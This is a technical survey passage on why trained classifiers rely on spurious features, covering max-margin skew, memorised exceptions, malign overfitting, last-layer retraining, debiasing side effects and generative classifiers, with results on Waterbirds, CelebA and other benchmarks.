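Neither matching nor a product of experts changes the max-margin classifier, as long as r never outputs exactly 0 or 1. Matching with reused partners is equivalent to weighting. In a product of experts, adding r's log-odds has nearly the same effect as multiplying the loss by a constant once the loss is small.

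### Two reasons to use S in an easy task

None of this explains why the max-margin classifier would use S at all. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which there seems to be no reason to use S. In these tasks, a linear function of C determines the label perfectly, the distribution of C never changes, C ⟂ S | Y, S takes only two values in training, and the input lists C and S separately. The best possible classifier then ignores S even without balancing. Trained linear classifiers can still use S, for two reasons.

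**Geometric skew.** On handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a max-margin classifier needs larger coefficients to fit more examples. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the coefficients needed to fit all the examples using C alone, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for the minority, where S disagrees with Y. If the minority is small, it takes smaller coefficients to fit the majority with S and use C only for the minority. When S is coded as ±1, its coefficient w_S satisfies

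1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_S ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1

If ‖w_min‖ is 1% of ‖w_all‖, then w_S is at least 0.8. Reversing S lowers the margin of a majority example by at least 1.6, so f misclassifies any such example that had a margin of 1. The lower bound on w_S is uninformative when the ratio is above 25%. Weighting changes neither norm, so it does not remove this skew.

**Statistical skew.** Suppose C and S are each +1 or −1, and C always equals Y. The max-margin classifier then ignores S, but gradient descent approaches that classifier very slowly. With exponential loss, which behaves much like log loss, the coefficient on S settles near ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of examples in which S agrees with Y. At p = 95% this is 1.47, while the coefficient on C grows only with the logarithm of training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the influence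 of S relative to C shrinks in proportion to 1 / ln t, where t is training time, so halving it requires roughly squaring t.

Weighting helps with this skew but not the other. Balanced weights make p effectively 50% and the coefficient on S zero. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that repeating examples can affect real networks. They started with a dataset containing two copies of each image, one with S agreeing with the label and one with S disagreeing. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The set of distinct images stayed the same, so the geometry did too, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on S.

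### Memorizing the exceptions

A network that uses S must still fit the training examples that contradict it. Puli and colleagues show how it can do this without learning the core feature. They generated 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the core feature, which always equaled the label. Another was S, which agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. A linear classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training data but less than 40% on test data where S agreed with the label only 10% of the time. On new examples where S disagreed with the label, the classifier was right about 30% of the time.

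The classifier had used the noise in the exceptions to fit them, which takes only small coefficients. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples are exceptions and each example has 10,000 noise inputs. The noise in different examples is nearly unrelated, so a pattern that matches the noise in the 10 exceptions hardly affects the other 990.

| How the classifier fits the data | Sum of squared coefficients |
|---|---|
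| core feature for all 1,000 | 1 |
| noise for all 1,000 | about 0.1 |
| S for the 990, noise for the 10 exceptions | about 0.014 |

The max-margin classifier therefore relies almost entirely on S and on memorized noise, even though the core feature alone would fit every training example. It misclassifies nearly every new exception. Giving each of the 10 exceptions 99 times its weight would balance the data exactly but would not change any number in the table.

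Discarding 980 of the 990 ordinary examples would make S useless. But the classifier could then fit the remaining 20 examples using noise alone, with a sum of squares of about 0.002, so it would hardly learn the core feature either. Puli and colleagues warn that models overfit more easily on subsampled data.

Their Theorem 1 makes the argument precise for data of this kind. It assumes that the number of examples n is large, the number of exceptions k is below n/10, the number of inputs d is at least C₁ · k · log(3n), and S is scaled up by more than C₂ · √(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin classifier depends more on S than on the core feature and does no better than chance on new exceptions. This can happen even when there are fewer coefficients than examples. The experiment is at the edge of the condition on k, since about a tenth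 of its examples were exceptions.

### Malign overfitting

Choosing a different perfectly fitting classifier may not solve the problem. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) consider linear classifiers whose inputs combine a core signal, a spurious signal S and normally distributed noise. The algorithm receives data from two environments, along with the environment each example came from. The link between S and the label Y is at full strength in one environment and different in the other. The setup assumes that the second link is not too strongly reversed, unless the second environment has few examples.

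For any sample sizes above 65 and any required margin up to a limit, they prove that some signal strengths and some large number of inputs make all of the following true, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm finds a classifier with an error as small as desired, whatever the relation between S and Y.
2. Some classifier learned from the data fits all the training examples with the required margin.
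3. Any classifier that an algorithm learns from the data and that fits them with this margin is wrong at least half the time under some relation between S and Y.

The last result treats the directions of the two signals as random and unknown to the algorithm. Some classifier ignores S and fits every example, but the data do not contain enough information to find it. The theorem shows only that some datasets are like this.

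A perfect fit also disables the penalties that invariant learning uses. When the loss is close to zero in every group, so is its variance across groups, which V-REx penalizes. The IRM penalty disappears as well, because rescaling the outputs can no longer reduce the loss by much.

Wald and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network. They penalized the gap between the two backgrounds in the false negative rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier misses. The penalty reduced the gap until the classifier had about 1,000 features and began to fit every training picture. Beyond that point, the penalty had no effect on test pictures. Their two-stage method trained one classifier for each background, then applied the penalty only while learning how to combine the two outputs. This reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless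 of the number of features, because a combination of two numbers cannot fit every training picture.

### Encoding S and using it

Most networks have a backbone, which turns the input into internal features, and a head, the last layer, which turns those features into a prediction. The backbone can encode S without the head using it, and the head can rely on S even when the backbone also encodes C.

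In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found strong evidence of the latter. They trained networks by ERM on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Background matches bird in training | Ordinary test pictures | Grey background |
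|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without exceptions recognized the birds when the background was removed. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have already learned to recognize birds. But networks without pretraining gave similar results on images with a simple digit above a harder picture. When the two always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%, yet a new linear classifier could identify the harder picture from the network's internal features when that picture was a digit or a garment. It could not identify cars and trucks well.

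Deep feature reweighting, the remedy of Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the backbone and retrains the head on a small held-out set in which every combination of S and Y is equally common. Retraining on held-out data worked much better than reusing the training data, whose exceptions the backbone may already have memorized. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) reran the method with their own code in *BiasFlow*. Compared with ERM, it raised worst-group accuracy from 43.9% to 80.6% on CelebA, from 79.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds, and from 56.7% to 78.1% on UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. On UrbanCars, however, it lowered accuracy on ordinary data from 97.5% to 86.8%. The method requires annotations of S for the held-out examples.

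A new head can use only what the backbone still provides. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained two copies together, one on clean images and one on images with a shortcut. The copies shared some blocks, and those blocks learned from only one kind of image. They then compared errors on clean test images to measure how much the shared blocks contributed.

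No single block accounted for all of the lost accuracy. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding S, and later layers mostly by losing core features. The pattern varied across datasets and architectures, so Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend tailoring remedies to the dataset and architecture. Their results are compatible with the success of a new head, because a backbone can lose some core information and still retain enough to classify most images.

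### A robust output on a biased backbone

Deng and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the finished classifier does well but its backbone still encodes S. A network trained with Group DRO to recognize blond hair in CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. When they froze its backbone and trained a new head on the original biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% with an ERM backbone. A separate probe predicted gender from the Group DRO features with 92.5% accuracy.

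A model can therefore have high worst-group accuracy without an invariant backbone. As Deng and colleagues acknowledge, the result also doesn't show that the original head used gender. Being spurious-free restricts only a target's output, not its internal features. The result matters most to anyone reusing the backbone, since a new head trained on biased data can reintroduce the shortcut.

They also added a penalty that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour. This raised the new head's worst-group accuracy to 64.1% and lowered the probe's accuracy to 72.2%. The original head's worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.3% to 88.0%, so that measure alone would not have revealed most of the change. The penalty needs annotations of S. It aligns only averages, so a probe can still recover some information about gender.

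### Moving to a shortcut the reference does not cover

Debiasing can also reduce a model's reliance on one spurious feature while increasing its reliance on another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six tasks with two artificial cues each. The known cue was a particular word or number, and the hidden cue was an overlap between the two halves of the input. The reference model used only the known cue.

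Without debiasing, BERT's predictions matched the label indicated by the known cue 85% to 99% of the time. Weighting and the product of experts lowered this to about 50%, the rate a model would get if it ignored the cue. The table shows the same measure for the hidden cue.

| Task | No debiasing | Weighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compare two numbers | 53% | 59% | 60% | 59% |
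| compare two sums | 61% | 90% | 63% | 56% |
| test divisibility | 69% | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| synonym or antonym | 75% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| "and" / "or" logic | 64% | 90% | 75% | 63% |
| resolve a pronoun | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65% |

Weighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue in every task, while confidence regularization did so in only three. A test of the known cue would have shown a clear success. Accuracy on examples with neither cue changed little. For weighting and the product of experts, the change ranged from a six-point drop to a three-point gain.

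The theorems require an ideal reference, so this doesn't contradict them. The hidden cue stayed predictive, and the network no longer had an easier cue to rely on. The effect was largest when the task was hard. Without the cues, BERT never did better than chance on divisibility or pronouns. In a version of the data with no hidden cue, debiasing left it close to chance on both.

Ravichander and colleagues obtained similar results with a larger model, DeBERTa, but they caution that their datasets are mostly synthetic and contain at most two biases. In Schrouff and colleagues' later experiment with the green cross, penalizing one spurious feature also seemed to push f towards using another.

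### Stopping before the fit is perfect

If perfect fitting causes the problem, stopping training earlier or limiting the margins should help. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under ERM varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large coefficients. The best network came from the 13th pass through the data and still had a loss of about 0.4, both on examples that followed the shortcut and on those that did not.

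They also tested penalties that keep margins similar across examples. One adds λ · f(x)² to the loss. Relying on S raises the margins of ordinary examples and lowers those of exceptions, so a classifier with equal margins cannot rely on S. For their linear task with fewer inputs than examples, they prove that a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious features are mentions of demographic groups.

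| Dataset | Validation data annotated with S | ERM | Just Train Twice | ERM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | yes | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| CelebA | no | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| Waterbirds | yes | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| Waterbirds | no | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| CivilComments | yes | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| CivilComments | no | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

On CelebA, using annotated data to choose the settings and stopping point improved ERM by 15 points, about the same gain as the penalty gave without annotations. Each figure averages only two runs, and ERM's CelebA results varied widely.

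A linear network can still prefer the shortcut when margins are controlled, as Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* for data that form clusters, with examples varying around each cluster's centre. For example, four clusters might have centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, with two holding 45% of the data each and two holding 5% each. With squared-error loss and a variance of 0.1 around each centre, the classifier's coefficients are 0.82 for the large clusters and 0.33 for the small ones. With a variance of 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 0.998 and 0.98. Margins cannot be exactly equal when examples vary in this way, so the result is compatible with the proof of Puli and colleagues. Weighting the clusters equally would equalize these coefficients, because this classifier does not fit every example.

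### Modelling the whole input

A generative classifier learns what inputs of each class look like, P(X | Y), and then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely class. It has to keep learning after it finds a shortcut, because it must also model the rest of the input. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained such classifiers using diffusion models for images and a small language model for text. The table compares them with ERM on data like the training data and on shifted data (the worst group or a new source). Camelyon contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images.

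| Dataset | ERM, ordinary | ERM, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifts without annotations of S, but lost almost 11 points on ordinary CivilComments data. On CelebA, balancing the two classes raised an ordinary classifier to 68.9%, nearly as high as the generative one. Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch, which made the comparison fair, but ERM scored far below its usual level on Waterbirds as a result. Deng and colleagues reached 91.3% on Waterbirds using pretrained networks with a retrained head.

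A generative classifier that learned P(X | Y) perfectly would output P(Y | X), which is also the optimum for ERM. This optimum can ignore the background on Waterbirds, but it uses colour on Colored MNIST. Even a perfect generative classifier would need balanced training data to ignore colour there.
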